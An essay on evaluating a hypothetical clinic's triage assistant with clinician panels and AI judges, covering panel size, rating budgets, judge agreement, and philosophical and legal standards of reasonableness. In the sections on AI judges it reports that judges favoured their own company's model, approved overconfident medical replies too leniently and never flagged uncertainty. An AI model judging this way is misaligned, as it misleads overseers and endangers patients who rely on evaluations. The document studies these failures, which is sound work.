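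The study also hid which chatbot had written each answer, since raters may be harsher or kinder to an answer when they know its source. The clinic could hide whether a category came from the assistant or a clinician by mixing the two sets and presenting them in the same format. This is harder with free text because the style may reveal that an AI system wrote it. The clinic could ask raters to guess the source of each answer and check whether they do better than chance.

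Clinicians who supply their own answers should do so before seeing the assistant's. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of mammograms in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. If the clinic showed its panel the assistant's answers first, the panel might copy the assistant's mistakes, and those errors would count as agreement.

Raters can influence one another in the same way, so they should record their answers before any discussion. In *Cross-Domain Chest Radiograph Report Generation Under Dataset Shift*, two reviewers each made 270 assessments of AI-written X-ray reports. Their ratings triggered a consensus procedure on 245 items, mostly because the triggers were very sensitive. The reviewers settled 207 of these by discussion, and a third reviewer decided the other 38. These totals don't show how often a reviewer conceded because of something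 in the X-ray rather than because the other was more senior or more stubborn, but the original ratings at least show who changed their mind.

After the discussion, the evaluators have to choose between giving one verdict and recording the split. Goldfarb and colleagues have a senior expert decide ordinary disagreements. Where reasonable experts disagree deeply, a larger group considers the item under the same guidelines and takes a majority vote if it can't agree either. The larger group makes the result less dependent on two or three people, but it still produces a single label. Goldfarb and colleagues recognise that this discards meaningful ambiguity, and they plan to record that ambiguity in future.

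*Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) keeps the full spread of human answers only for questions on which people disagree. Raters agreed well on whether an item was political (alpha 0.81), so the evaluators used the majority answer as the label. For questions with low agreement, they compared a model's predicted probabilities with the spread of human answers. *STABLEVAL* (2026) compared ways of combining votes. The choice of method had little effect on how stable the rankings of AI systems were when raters largely agreed, and the most effect when they disagreed.

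A majority vote is especially risky when judging safety. The bladder-pain study used one, so an answer that one of the three urologists thought unsafe still counted as safe. The clinic could have someone reread every answer that even one clinician calls dangerous. That single vote should not be enough to reject the answer, since the clinician may have misread it.

### What a small panel misses

Panels in medical AI are often small. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges. Thirteen had no validation by human experts, and the others used a median of three.

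Suppose 20% of suitable clinicians would accept one of the assistant's answers. The chance that all three members of a randomly chosen panel would reject it is 0.8³, or about 0.51. For a panel of ten, the chance is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11.

| Share of clinicians who would accept the answer | Chance that none of 3 would | Chance that none of 5 would | Chance that none of 10 would | Panel size that brings the chance below 5% |
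|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 29 |
| 20% | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 14 |
| 40% | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 6 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.03 | less than 0.01 | 5 |

So if all three clinicians reject an answer, the clinic can report that nobody on the panel accepted it, but not that no reasonable clinician would. Even an answer that 63% of clinicians would accept has about a 5% chance of being rejected by all three. With a panel of five, the same chance of unanimous rejection applies to an answer that 45% would accept, and with a panel of ten, to one that 26% would accept.

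How much this matters depends on what share of clinicians must accept an answer for it to pass. If the clinic requires half, an answer with 20% support should fail anyway, and rejection by all five clinicians is fairly strong evidence that support is below half. If the clinic requires only a fifth, a panel of five is too small to justify failing an answer, and even a panel of ten has an 11% chance of including nobody who accepts an answer with 20% support.

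Small panels miss dangers in the same way. In the hypospadias study, a panel of eight reviewers raised nine severe safety flags on five AI answers, an average of fewer than two per answer. The study still describes their convergence as strong, because four of the five errors were each caught by more than one reviewer. If exactly two of the eight would flag an answer as severe, a panel of three chosen at random from the eight would include neither of them 36% of the time.

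These calculations assume that the clinic picks its panel at random from all suitable clinicians. Suppose instead that it picks ten clinicians from one randomly chosen hospital, that clinicians at the same hospital always agree, and that those at one hospital in five would accept the answer. The ten would then provide no more information than one, and the chance that none of them would accept the answer would be 0.8 instead of 0.11. Clinicians at real hospitals don't agree that closely, but two from each of five hospitals are still likely to provide more information than ten from one.

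The clinic can enlarge the panel for only the seven messages where its assistant gave an answer that nobody on the panel had chosen. Asking five more clinicians whether they would accept those answers takes 35 extra ratings, instead of the 500 needed to double the panel for every message. The clinic should also ask the original five, who have so far given only their first choices.

### More messages or more clinicians?

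Suppose the clinic can pay for 1,000 ratings. It could have one clinician rate each of 1,000 messages, ten clinicians rate each of 100, or 100 clinicians rate each of ten. The best choice depends on what the clinic wants to know.

If it wants only the average share of clinicians who accept the assistant's answers, it should choose more messages. Let p be the share who would accept the answer to a particular message, N the number of messages and K the number of clinicians per message. If a fresh set of clinicians rates each message, the squared standard error of the average is:

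SE² = Var(p) / N + mean of p(1 − p) / (N × K)

The second term stays the same however the clinic divides its 1,000 ratings, but the first shrinks as N grows. Suppose all clinicians accept one half of the answers, and 60% of them accept each answer in the other half. The standard error is then 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 messages, 2.3 with 100 and 6.4 with ten. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly reports that rankings of systems were consistently more stable when each document had one rating than when half as many documents had two.

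But with one rating per message, the clinic cannot tell which answers are contested. Studies that compare the whole spread of answers have therefore favoured more raters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, on a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item can give more reproducible results than fewer. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) also found that adding raters helped more than adding items. In its five datasets, 1,000 ratings or fewer in total were enough to capture the spread of human answers, provided each item had more than ten.

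Those studies treated the ratings of different items as independent. But the same person usually rates many items, and a lenient clinician will be lenient on all of them. Averaging out that leniency requires more clinicians rather than more messages. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect by simulating two AI models from real human ratings. One model answered as the human raters did, and the other did too, except that the researchers randomly altered a set share of its answers. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to show, at the usual 0.05 significance level, that the first model was better.

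The table shows the results when the researchers altered 30% of the second model's answers. The number in brackets is how many ratings per item worked best at that budget. The toxicity dataset consists of social media comments that people rated in batches.

| Dataset | Simulation keeps track of raters | Ratings needed to compare majority answers | Ratings needed to compare the spread of answers |
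|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | Yes | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| DICES-350 | No | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (40) |
| D3code | No | 10,000 (100) | 1,000 (100) |
| Toxicity | Yes | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (20) |
| Toxicity | No | 500 (1) | 500 (9) |

Keeping track of raters weakened the evidence in both datasets where the researchers tried it. On the toxicity comments, it raised the number of ratings needed to compare majority answers from 500 to 2,500. The choice of measure mattered more when the difference between the models was smaller. When the researchers altered only 20% of the answers and kept track of raters on DICES-350, they could not separate the models by majority answers even with 50,000 ratings, but they could by the spread with 2,500.

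Pandita and colleagues suspect that a small number of raters explains why one rating per comment seems to be enough to compare majority answers in the toxicity results. When they cut DICES-350 down to five raters, its results began to look like those for toxicity. A simulation that reuses a few people's answers cannot show what others would have said.

The opposite extreme, 100 raters on each of ten conversations, would also suit the clinic poorly. The simulated errors fell at random, so any ten conversations would contain some, but a real assistant may fail only on certain kinds of message. If 5% of messages are emergencies, a random ten will contain none 60% of the time. Extra raters help most when comparing spreads, which is less relevant here because the clinic's assistant gives one answer per message.

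Three ratings per item may be enough for an overall pass or fail if the test has plenty of items. Omar and colleagues recommend at least 100 items for their test. When they used ten ratings per item instead of three, 49 of 55 results stayed the same. Three of the six that changed were on DICES-350, where raters' backgrounds had already affected the verdict. These results are for whole tests, though, and three ratings are still too few to call any single answer unreasonable.

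The clinic can use its budget in stages. Its five clinicians have already given 500 ratings on 100 messages. It could then ask five more clinicians to rate the 45 messages on which the panel split and the seven on which the assistant matched nobody, which would take another 260 ratings. The clinic should still compute the overall score from the first 500 ratings, since it would choose some messages for a second look because the assistant seemed to do badly on them. With the remaining 240 ratings, five clinicians could sort 48 new messages. A random sample of 48 from the ordinary inbox would include only two or three emergencies, so the clinic should deliberately pick messages that are likely to be urgent and report those results separately.

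## Can AI systems stand in for the human panel?

The invented clinic's five clinicians made 500 ratings to sort 100 messages. An AI system could sort thousands of messages overnight, so the clinic might wonder whether it still needs the clinicians to rate them.

AI raters could do two different jobs. An AI judge scores the assistant's outputs, such as by deciding whether "doctor this week" is a safe answer for the woman with the sore calf. A simulated panel predicts how people would judge that answer, such as what share of clinicians would accept it. The two should give different results when people make mistakes. If half of all clinicians would overlook the woman's long flight, a good simulation should overlook it half the time, while a good judge should take it into account.

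### Judging with an expert's answer to hand

Some of the most favourable evidence for AI judges comes from South African hospitals. In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) tested a jury of three models (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) on 3,334 diagnoses from 300 hospital cases. Most of the diagnoses came from other AI models, and the rest from the doctors who had treated the patients. For each case, two specialists agreed on their own diagnosis. The specialists then scored 330 of the diagnoses from one to five on several points, including accuracy and risk to the patient. Each AI judge scored all 3,334, and the jury's score was the average of the three. A second group of specialists rescored 30 of the diagnoses to show how much human panels differ.

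The jury was stricter than the specialists. It gave exactly the same score as the first group 20% to 32% of the time, while the second group did so 30% to 37% of the time. But the jury's ranking of the diagnoses was closer to the first group's than the second group's was, although not all of these differences were statistically significant. Because the jury was strict in a consistent way, Rouillard and colleagues could correct its scores with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from the jury's scores to the specialists'. After this correction, the jury and the specialists ranked the systems that had made the diagnoses in nearly the same order.

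The worst mistake in this task is to call a dangerous diagnosis harmless. Rouillard and colleagues counted a severe error whenever the first specialists gave a diagnosis one or two points for safety and another evaluator gave it at least three points more. The AI jury made this error on 4.2% of dangerous diagnoses (about four of 95) and the second human group on 16.7% (two of 12), so one human error more or less would change the comparison a lot. Some of the AI judges' errors were also doubtful. In one case, the specialists had marked a diagnosis as dangerous because they thought it left out tuberculosis, which it had included. In another, they had considered the patient's age, which the judges did not know.

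However, the jury's instructions included the specialists' own diagnosis and reasoning for each case, presented as the correct answer. The study therefore supports using AI judges to compare an answer with an expert's, but it does not test whether they could have diagnosed the patient themselves. Using AI judges this way could still save a lot of work, because the specialists have to settle each case only once and the jury can then score any number of AI systems on it. The clinic could do the same if its assistant began to write advice instead of choosing from three categories.

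AI judges have done worse elsewhere. Rouillard and colleagues cite a study of clinical support in Rwanda in which even the best judges matched experts on only four of 11 criteria. The judges were less accurate in Kinyarwanda and missed demographic biases that local doctors noticed.

### Judging without one

One benchmark shows how much a reference answer matters. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers on astrophysics and machine learning, then had 12 AI systems review the papers. Panels of three AI judges evaluated the reviews. For the planted errors, the judges had a record of each error and only had to decide whether the review had caught it. Their verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. For problems that reviewers raised in untouched copies of the papers, the judges had to decide without such a record whether the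 problem was real. On general issues, such as inconsistencies between sections, the correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.58.

The judges without an answer key could see the whole paper, so a lack of context does not explain the drop. One of the three models differed between the two panels, but correlations were low for every pair of judges. Deciding whether an answer is reasonable, as the clinic must, is more like judging without an answer key than with one. Zubeldia and colleagues compared the judges with a person on only one paper, and only for planted errors. That comparison gives slight support for using AI judges with an answer key, but the study has no human comparison to support using them without one.

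*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) compares AI judges with clinicians on a question that has no answer key. Afrasyab took 50 medical conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message in each. A good reply would point out that information was missing, ask for it, or at least avoid a confident answer. Four models replied to each conversation, and the same four models then judged all 200 replies. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, rated a sample of 50 replies without knowing which model had written them or how the AI judges had voted.

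| Rater | Share of the 50 replies rated appropriate |
|---|---|
| Stricter independent clinician | 52% |
| Afrasyab | 54% |
| More lenient independent clinician | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |

All four judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other one, so the choice of clinician matters about as much as the choice of judge. The three humans had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, partly because Afrasyab agreed with the stricter clinician on 47 of the 50 replies. The two independent clinicians had a kappa of only 0.47. A majority vote of the three therefore mostly matches the ratings that Afrasyab and the stricter clinician shared.

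The deletions were also crude. The sample drew on 33 shortened messages, and when Afrasyab checked them, 14 could still be answered and seven were requests for rewriting or administrative help. Removing such cases left 28 replies, all to clinical questions with important information missing. On these replies, the gap between the AI judges and the human majority grew from 21 to 29 percentage points, so the unsuitable messages had not caused the gap.

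Patients often leave things out of their messages, so this kind of leniency would affect the clinic. An AI judge might approve a confident "self-care" answer to a message that never mentions how long the pain has lasted. The study supports having clinicians check what AI judges approve, but it is too small to show how large a correction another clinic should make.

### Judges from the same company

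In Afrasyab's study, GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own replies, while the other three judges approved 70% of them on average. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it had the second-lowest rate of overconfident replies among the four models. When all the judges came from other companies, it ranked third, just ahead of last place.

Some of this gap was general leniency, because GPT-5.5 was also more lenient than the other judges on its rivals' replies. Afrasyab subtracted this extra leniency, which reduced the gap from 16 percentage points to 11. Across all four companies, judges still favoured replies from their own company's model after a similar adjustment (p = 0.04). Afrasyab compared the real pairing of judges and models with all 24 possible pairings. The real one showed the strongest effect, so the p-value was 1/24, or about 0.04, the lowest the test could give. For GPT-5.5 on its own, the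 effect could still be due to chance. Each company also had only one model in the study, so the judges may simply have preferred a familiar style of writing.

The other two studies found no favouritism. In Rouillard and colleagues' study, judges did not score diagnoses from their own company's models any higher. In the peer-review benchmark, a judge from the reviewer's own company was on average 1.4 percentage points less likely than other judges to credit the reviewer with finding a planted error in astrophysics, and about equally likely in machine learning. The judges in both studies had a reference answer, which may have made their scores depend less on taste. A reference answer may not remove the bias completely, since Pombal and colleagues, cited by Afrasyab, found self-preference even when judges scored answers against objective criteria. The clinic can avoid most of the risk by choosing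 judges from companies that did not make the model behind its assistant.

### Why adding judges helps so little

Using several judges seems an obvious remedy for the mistakes of one. How well it works depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each of k judges gives scores with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The sum of the errors then has k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

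σ²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

| Judges | Variance left if r = 0 | Variance left if r = 0.3 | Variance left if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% | 73% |
| 5 | 20% | 44% | 68% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 64% |
| No limit | 0% | 30% | 60% |

If the errors are independent, ten judges remove 90% of the variance. If r is 0.6, three judges remove 27% of it, and adding more can never remove more than 40%. The formula also covers only errors that vary from item to item. If all the judges are too lenient by the same amount, their average is too.

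The scores of Rouillard and colleagues' three judges correlated at 0.57 to 0.76. These figures are not quite the r in the formula, because good judges' scores should correlate whenever some diagnoses are better than others. The severe errors are more direct evidence of shared mistakes. At least one judge made a severe error on eight of the dangerous diagnoses, and at least two judges did on five of those eight. If the judges had made errors at the same rates but independently, fewer than one such overlap would be expected. The jury's 4.2% was slightly worse than the 3.2% of its best member, o3. Some of the overlap must come from cases in which the specialists were mistaken or knew more than the judges, but the jury gave little protection against severe errors on the dangerous diagnoses.

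Afrasyab's results point the same way. Accepting a reply when at least two of the four judges approved it gave a kappa of 0.30 with the stricter clinician, while Grok 4.3 alone reached 0.55. Requiring all four to approve gave 0.56, but that rule may have done better only because it is stricter, and it had almost no advantage when Afrasyab used the more lenient clinician as the standard. All these figures are imprecise because there were only 50 replies. The stricter clinician also rejected about a quarter of the 31 replies that all four judges approved.

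Members of a human panel share errors too, but the clinic can diversify the panel by recruiting from several hospitals. A panel of models trained on much of the same text is harder to diversify.

### Can disagreement show where to look?

AI judges could still be useful if the clinic could use their disagreements to decide which messages to send to a clinician. Their disagreements were useful for this to some extent in Afrasyab's study. Two or three of the four judges approved each of ten replies, and the stricter clinician approved only two of those ten.

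*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a study based on wargames, is less encouraging. In a wargame, an umpire decides whether each player's move succeeds, usually without a correct answer to consult. In the study, AI judges ruled on 378 moves from nine games of a scripted exercise about an AI security incident. The judges set each move's difficulty, and a die roll, kept the same for every judge, decided whether the move succeeded. One version used the median difficulty estimate from a panel of four models.

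The panel's outcome differed from that of the exercise's written rules on 40 moves. The panel changed 10.5% of outcomes when the four models' estimates were widely spread and 9.1% when the spread was narrow, and the correlation between spread and a changed outcome was 0.02. This gives little support to Epstein's prediction that outcomes would change more often on moves where the models disagreed widely. The changes largely cancelled out, raising the number of successful moves by only eight, so anyone comparing success rates would have missed most of them.

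This evidence against AI panels is weaker than it looks. A changed outcome means only that the panel's verdict differed from the rulebook's, and nobody knows which was right. Epstein ran the panel only once, so the correlation does not show whether a wide spread predicts that the panel will change its own verdict.

Epstein's more worrying finding for the clinic is that none of the four models gave a "not sure" answer in 1,511 rulings, though that option was available. The study defined "not sure" as confidence below 0.4, and the lowest confidence any model reported was 0.56. A clinic therefore may not be able to rely on its AI judges to flag the cases that need human help. Epstein compared the judges only with the rules and with each other, so the study doesn't show how accurate they are. It is also a single-author preprint that tests the exercise of Epstein's own organisation.

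### Simulating reasonable people

Interest in simulated panels has come mostly from lawyers, who often argue about what ordinary people would think but seldom survey them. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) suggests that judges, regulators and people who cannot afford a mock jury could ask language models instead. To test this, Arbel repeated three published studies of lay judgement with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. In the consent study, the models agreed with people that a lie about the essential nature of a transaction undermines consent more than other important lies do. In the contract study, both rated hidden fees as more enforceable than fair.

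The third study was Jaeger's 2021 experiment on negligence, in which custom affected people's verdicts and cost had no clear effect. Arbel gave seven models 99 invented identities, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic woman who leans Democrat, and the same four cases. The models made each decision in a new session, so they could not adjust an answer to fit an earlier one. Arbel also ran everything without the identities, which brought the planned total to 5,544 decisions.

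In the main analysis, every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro responded more to custom than to cost, as Jaeger's participants did. But both effects were larger in the models. On a 21-point scale of negligence, custom changed people's ratings by 5.0 points and the models' by 9.7. Cost changed people's ratings by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance, and the models' by 4.4. Arbel acknowledges that the models are better at identifying what matters to people than how much it matters. A lawyer could use them to choose which facts to test on a human mock jury, but not to predict its verdict.

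The models' training data may also have included the original study, since Jaeger's article appeared in 2021, years before the models came out. Arbel argues that measuring the difference between randomly assigned conditions avoids this risk, because a model in one session has no access to what the others were told. But a model that had learned Jaeger's conclusion could apply it in a single session once told that 90% of other firms take the precaution. A model repeating Jaeger's finding should have ignored cost, though, and these models did not, which counts against simple recall. Testing people and models on new cases before anyone publishes the results would settle the question better.

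The large number of decisions can give a false sense of precision. Running a model 1,000 times shows what that model tends to answer, but it adds no new people. Arbel's narrow confidence intervals therefore describe the seven models rather than the public.

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco of Duke University compared models with 500 people they recruited online. About half of the people gave the reasonable amount of 25 things, such as the length of a police traffic stop, and the rest gave the ideal amount. The researchers then asked 26 models the questions about reasonable amounts, 20 times each.

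Patel and colleagues conclude that the models did fairly well and none of their typical answers was wildly different from people's. This is generous on some questions. The median person thought it reasonable for the government to detain an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, while the models' median answer was 90 days. The models' answers also tended to be higher or lower than people's on 19 of the 25 questions, though most of these differences were moderate.

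Patel and colleagues see a possible leaning towards governments and companies in some of the differences between the models' answers and people's. The models allowed the state more time to bring a defendant to trial (12 weeks, against six for people), and they expected a car maker to spend less of its profits on extra safety features (5%, against 15%). Patel and colleagues also found that the models' answers were very slightly closer to those of men and of white, older and more educated people. The gap was largest for education, with a similarity score of 0.706 for people with a degree and 0.687 for the rest.

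Thirteen of the 25 questions came from a survey that Kevin Tobia had already published, so those might also have been in the models' training data. Judging by their subjects, these are the first 13 on the list. The models' answers differed significantly from people's on eight of those 13 questions and on 11 of the 12 new ones. Learning from the published survey could explain this gap, but the new questions may also be harder, and with so few questions the difference could easily be chance.

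The clearest failure was that the models' answers were too uniform. Nearly all of them said a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a flat, while people's answers varied much more. This would be a serious problem if simulated experts scored a script concordance test, because the credit for an answer depends on how many panel members gave it. In the earlier example of the swollen calf, six clinicians answered +1, three answered +2 and one answered 0. If ten simulated clinicians all answered +1, an answer of +2 would drop from half credit to none. A real clinician's expected score on that question would fall from 0.77 to 0.60, even though the simulated panel had correctly given the real panel's most common answer.

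### What the clinic would save

Cost is the usual argument for replacing people, but it is much stronger for replacing clinicians than for replacing members of the public. Patel and colleagues paid 500 participants an average of $12.57 an hour for a survey that took less than seven minutes, or about $700 in total before any fees. Mock juries cost more, up to $60,000 according to industry estimates that Arbel cites. A clinic that wants to know whether patients understand "doctor this week" can afford to ask them, and it could first use a simulation to find badly worded questions.

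AI judges don't get tired, but they don't always repeat their verdicts, so consistency is a weaker argument for using them than it seems. When Epstein ran two of the judges again on the same moves, they changed 14% to 16% of outcomes if they could set the difficulty freely, and 3% to 6% if they adjusted a number from the rulebook. The clinic should therefore give its judges a written standard and run them at least twice on the same messages.

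The strongest argument for using an AI judge is scale, but how much scale helps depends on how closely the judge agrees with clinicians. Suppose an AI judge checks 1,000 of the assistant's answers and approves 80%. A clinician then checks a random 100 of them, rejecting 15 that the judge approved and approving two that it rejected. The judge's approval rate is therefore about 13 percentage points too high, and the corrected rate is 67%, give or take about eight points. The clinician's 100 ratings alone would have given a margin of about nine points, so the 1,000 AI scores add only as much precision as about 30 more human ratings. If the judge had wrongly approved five of the 100 answers and agreed with the clinician on the rest, the margin would have been about five points, which would take more than 300 clinician ratings to match without the judge.

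The clinic can run the alternative annotator test on its own messages to find out how closely a judge agrees with its clinicians. That test can miss rare, serious errors, so clinicians should also review a random sample of the answers that the judges approve. If they review 60 and find none dangerous, the clinic can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the approved answers are dangerous. If they review about 300 and find none dangerous, that limit falls to 1%.

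## Is it circular to define reasonable by what reasonable people accept?

Every check on an AI judge at the invented clinic ends with a clinician reading a sample of its verdicts. The clinic trusts its clinicians because it considers them reasonable, and a sceptic may ask how it knows. The objection runs as follows:

1. An output is reasonable if reasonable observers would accept it.
2. An observer is reasonable if they accept reasonable outputs.
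3. So nobody can identify the reasonable outputs before the reasonable observers, or the observers before the outputs.

Suppose the clinicians at one hospital would accept "doctor this week" for the woman with the sore calf, and those at another would reject it. If we assume the accepting clinicians are reasonable, then the answer is reasonable, and accepting it confirms that they are. The same reasoning supports the rejecting clinicians if we start by assuming that they are the reasonable ones. Both conclusions are consistent with the two definitions, so the definitions cannot help anyone choose between the hospitals.

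An evaluation can be circular in four ways. The definition may be circular, as it is here. The choice of raters may be circular, if the clinic keeps only those who agree with one another and then cites their agreement as proof of their quality. The validation of an AI judge may be circular, if the clinic tests the judge against ratings that were used to develop it. Circularity may also develop over time, if working with the assistant changes what clinicians expect and the clinic then asks them whether the assistant meets their expectations.

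### Hume's true judges

The best-known attempt to escape a circular definition comes from art criticism. David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), held that beauty is a feeling in the observer rather than a quality of the object, but that some observers judge better than others. His standard is the joint verdict of "true judges", who have five qualities: good sense, delicacy of taste, practice, experience comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Peter Kivy, in *Hume's standard of taste* (1967), described the apparent circle, in which good works are those that good critics approve, good critics have the five qualities, and critics have those qualities if they approve good works.

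Hume saw the difficulty and answered that whether someone has the qualities is a question of fact. Kivy thought this worked for good sense and freedom from prejudice, which we can recognise in a person without looking at any art. The clinic, too, can find out whether a clinician reasons well from evidence or owns shares in the company that sells the assistant. Delicacy of taste, the ability to notice fine details that please or displease, is harder to identify. Kivy proposed inferring it from a person's general emotional sensitivity. In *Not Circular*, Windsor (2023) objects that Hume recommended cultivating delicate taste as a remedy for excessive emotional sensitivity, which suggests that sensitive people do not yet have it.

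Windsor finds a better way out of the circularity in a story that Hume took from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. The key shows that both men were right, without relying on anyone's palate. Windsor argues that the test of time serves the same purpose in art. Works that have pleased people in many countries and centuries supply general rules about what pleases, and critics can use those rules to show that they have noticed something others missed. The test does not depend on critics, because they have no special say in which works last.

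The test of time is unreliable, as Windsor concedes. Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth. The test also can't help evaluate an AI assistant that is two years old. But the clinic can run a test closer to the key in the cask by writing ten practice messages that each mention a warning sign in passing, such as a long flight, and asking its clinicians to list the signs they noticed. A clinician who misses seven of the ten has done badly, whatever the right category for each message was. The exercise identifies clinicians who notice warning signs, but it doesn't determine how much risk they should accept.

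Kivy raised a second problem, an infinite regress. Saying that a critic has good sense is partly praise, so someone has to judge that good sense is the right quality to look for. Hume believed all mankind would agree on the value of his five qualities. Windsor is less sure, since some dance music may be best appreciated while drunk, and a critic may also need courage to defend work that offends the prejudices of the day. The clinic faces the same question if it prefers experienced clinicians, because experience can bring fixed habits as well as skill. This problem is milder than circularity, because the clinic can give reasons for preferring experience and other people can examine them.

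Hume accepted that true judges would sometimes disagree. He thought a reader might prefer Ovid at 20, Horace at 40 and perhaps Tacitus at 50, and that no standard could reconcile such preferences when neither side was at fault. This is close to the idea of an acceptable range.

### Competence without verdicts

The philosopher John Rawls designed a procedure to avoid this circle. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he hoped to find principles for settling conflicts of interest by studying how competent people judge real cases. If "competent" meant "applies the right principles", their judgements could not support those principles. He therefore defined competent judges only by their traits. They have normal intelligence, know the facts of the case, look for reasons on both sides, try to correct for their own biases, and can imagine other people's interests as if they were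 their own.

Rawls chose these traits because experience shows that they help people find things out, which partly answers Kivy's regress. He contrasted his method with ideologies that treat only members of a particular race or class as competent, though such membership has no known connection to knowledge. By the same reasoning, the clinic could defend choosing clinicians who have followed up many patients, but not choosing graduates of one famous medical school merely because of its name.

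Rawls also restricted which judgements count. The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the judgement, must have examined the facts carefully and must feel sure of it. Other competent judges must generally judge similar cases the same way. The clinic could easily adopt the first three conditions by excluding anyone with a stake in the assistant, allowing enough time for each message and asking clinicians to mark the ratings they were unsure of.

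The condition about agreement has a larger drawback. If the clinic kept only the messages on which all five clinicians agreed, it would have 55 left. The assistant matched the panel on 48 of these, or 87%, but that figure would leave out the 45 messages on which clinicians differed, including the one about the sore calf. Even so, Rawls's procedure sets aside only the contested judgements and keeps the dissenting judges, so it leaves the hard cases open instead of declaring the minority wrong.

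Rawls held that a principle must fit most considered judgements, but that if it passes the other tests, people may decide on reflection that the few judgements it conflicts with were mistaken. Critics including Peter Singer later asked why intuitive judgements should count as evidence, since a well-organised set of prejudices might fit its own principles perfectly. The clinic can partly answer this objection by looking at its patients' later health, which can provide evidence against both the panel's judgements and any rules drawn from them.

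### When mutual definition does no harm

Some philosophers accept the circle but deny that it matters, because explaining two ideas in terms of each other can still be informative. Windsor discusses James Noxon's defence of Hume along these lines. Noxon argued that great works survive because the people who care most about art preserve them, and that those people earn their reputation by appreciating such works. He thought this account appeared circular but was historically true. Windsor replies that Hume wanted to justify preferring some people's taste to others', which a history of how reputations grow cannot do.

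Both of them can be right, because they have different aims. If the clinic only wants to predict whether doctors will accept the assistant's advice, it can let the profession decide who counts as a good doctor, because the profession's opinion is what it wants to measure. If the clinic wants to tell patients that the advice is safe, it needs some reason to think that the profession is right.

*The Problem of Evaluation* (1984) describes an early test of a medical AI program, MYCIN, which advised doctors on treating infections. Evaluators reviewed its advice on 15 cases, treating the opinions of recognised experts as the gold standard. Experts owe their recognition largely to other experts, so approval from such a panel is good evidence that the program advises as respected specialists would, but weaker evidence that patients would recover.

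### Observers as evidence

The circularity disappears if acceptance is only evidence that an output is reasonable, not what makes it so. Whether an answer about the sore calf is reasonable then depends on the balance of reasons: the chance of a clot, the harm that delay could do and the burden of a night in the emergency department. Clinicians' judgments are useful because clinicians are good at recognising and weighing those reasons. The panel can still be wrong, even when it is unanimous, and someone has to be able to point that out.

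English medical law has moved towards this view. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctors gave without muscle relaxants and with little physical restraint. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

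Under the *Bolam* test, an answer can be defensible without majority support. The two clinicians who would have the woman with the sore calf see a doctor this week could be enough to defend the assistant, provided that they represent a responsible body of opinion. But if "responsible" means only that other doctors respect these doctors, the test is circular again, because the only check on doctors' opinions is the opinion of other doctors.

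The House of Lords addressed this question in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing difficulties, and a doctor failed to come when a nurse called her. He suffered a cardiac arrest and brain damage. The doctor said that she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, so the court had to decide whether that decision would have been negligent, and the experts disagreed. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a court must be satisfied that the experts' opinion has a logical basis and that they have weighed the risks against the benefits. If an opinion cannot withstand logical analysis, it is not responsible, however distinguished the experts. He expected judges to reject expert opinion on this ground only rarely, and the hospital won.

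*Bolitho* adds a check that doesn't depend on how many doctors agree, but it gives only modest protection because judges rarely use it. The clinic could apply it more often by asking any clinician who accepts a less urgent answer than the majority does to name the danger they considered and explain why waiting is tolerable. A reviewer can examine the claim that the message mentions no swelling or breathlessness and that a doctor would see the woman within two days, but can't examine "I wouldn't worry." The reviewer should come from outside the panel, since colleagues may share the assumption that needs checking.

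The UK Supreme Court took the idea of an independent standard furthest in a contract dispute. According to the court's press summary, *Healthcare at Home Limited (Appellant) v The Common Services Agency (Respondent) (Scotland)* (2014), a company that supplied medical services to Scottish health authorities had lost the competition for a replacement contract. European law required the award criteria to be clear to any "reasonably well-informed and normally diligent" bidder. Lord Reed explained in *Healthcare at Home Ltd v The Common Services Agency (Scotland)* (2014) that the court itself had to decide whether the criteria were clear enough for all such bidders to understand them in the same way, not whether the actual bidders had done so. Witnesses can therefore inform a court about the circumstances, but they cannot decide whether the criteria meet the standard.

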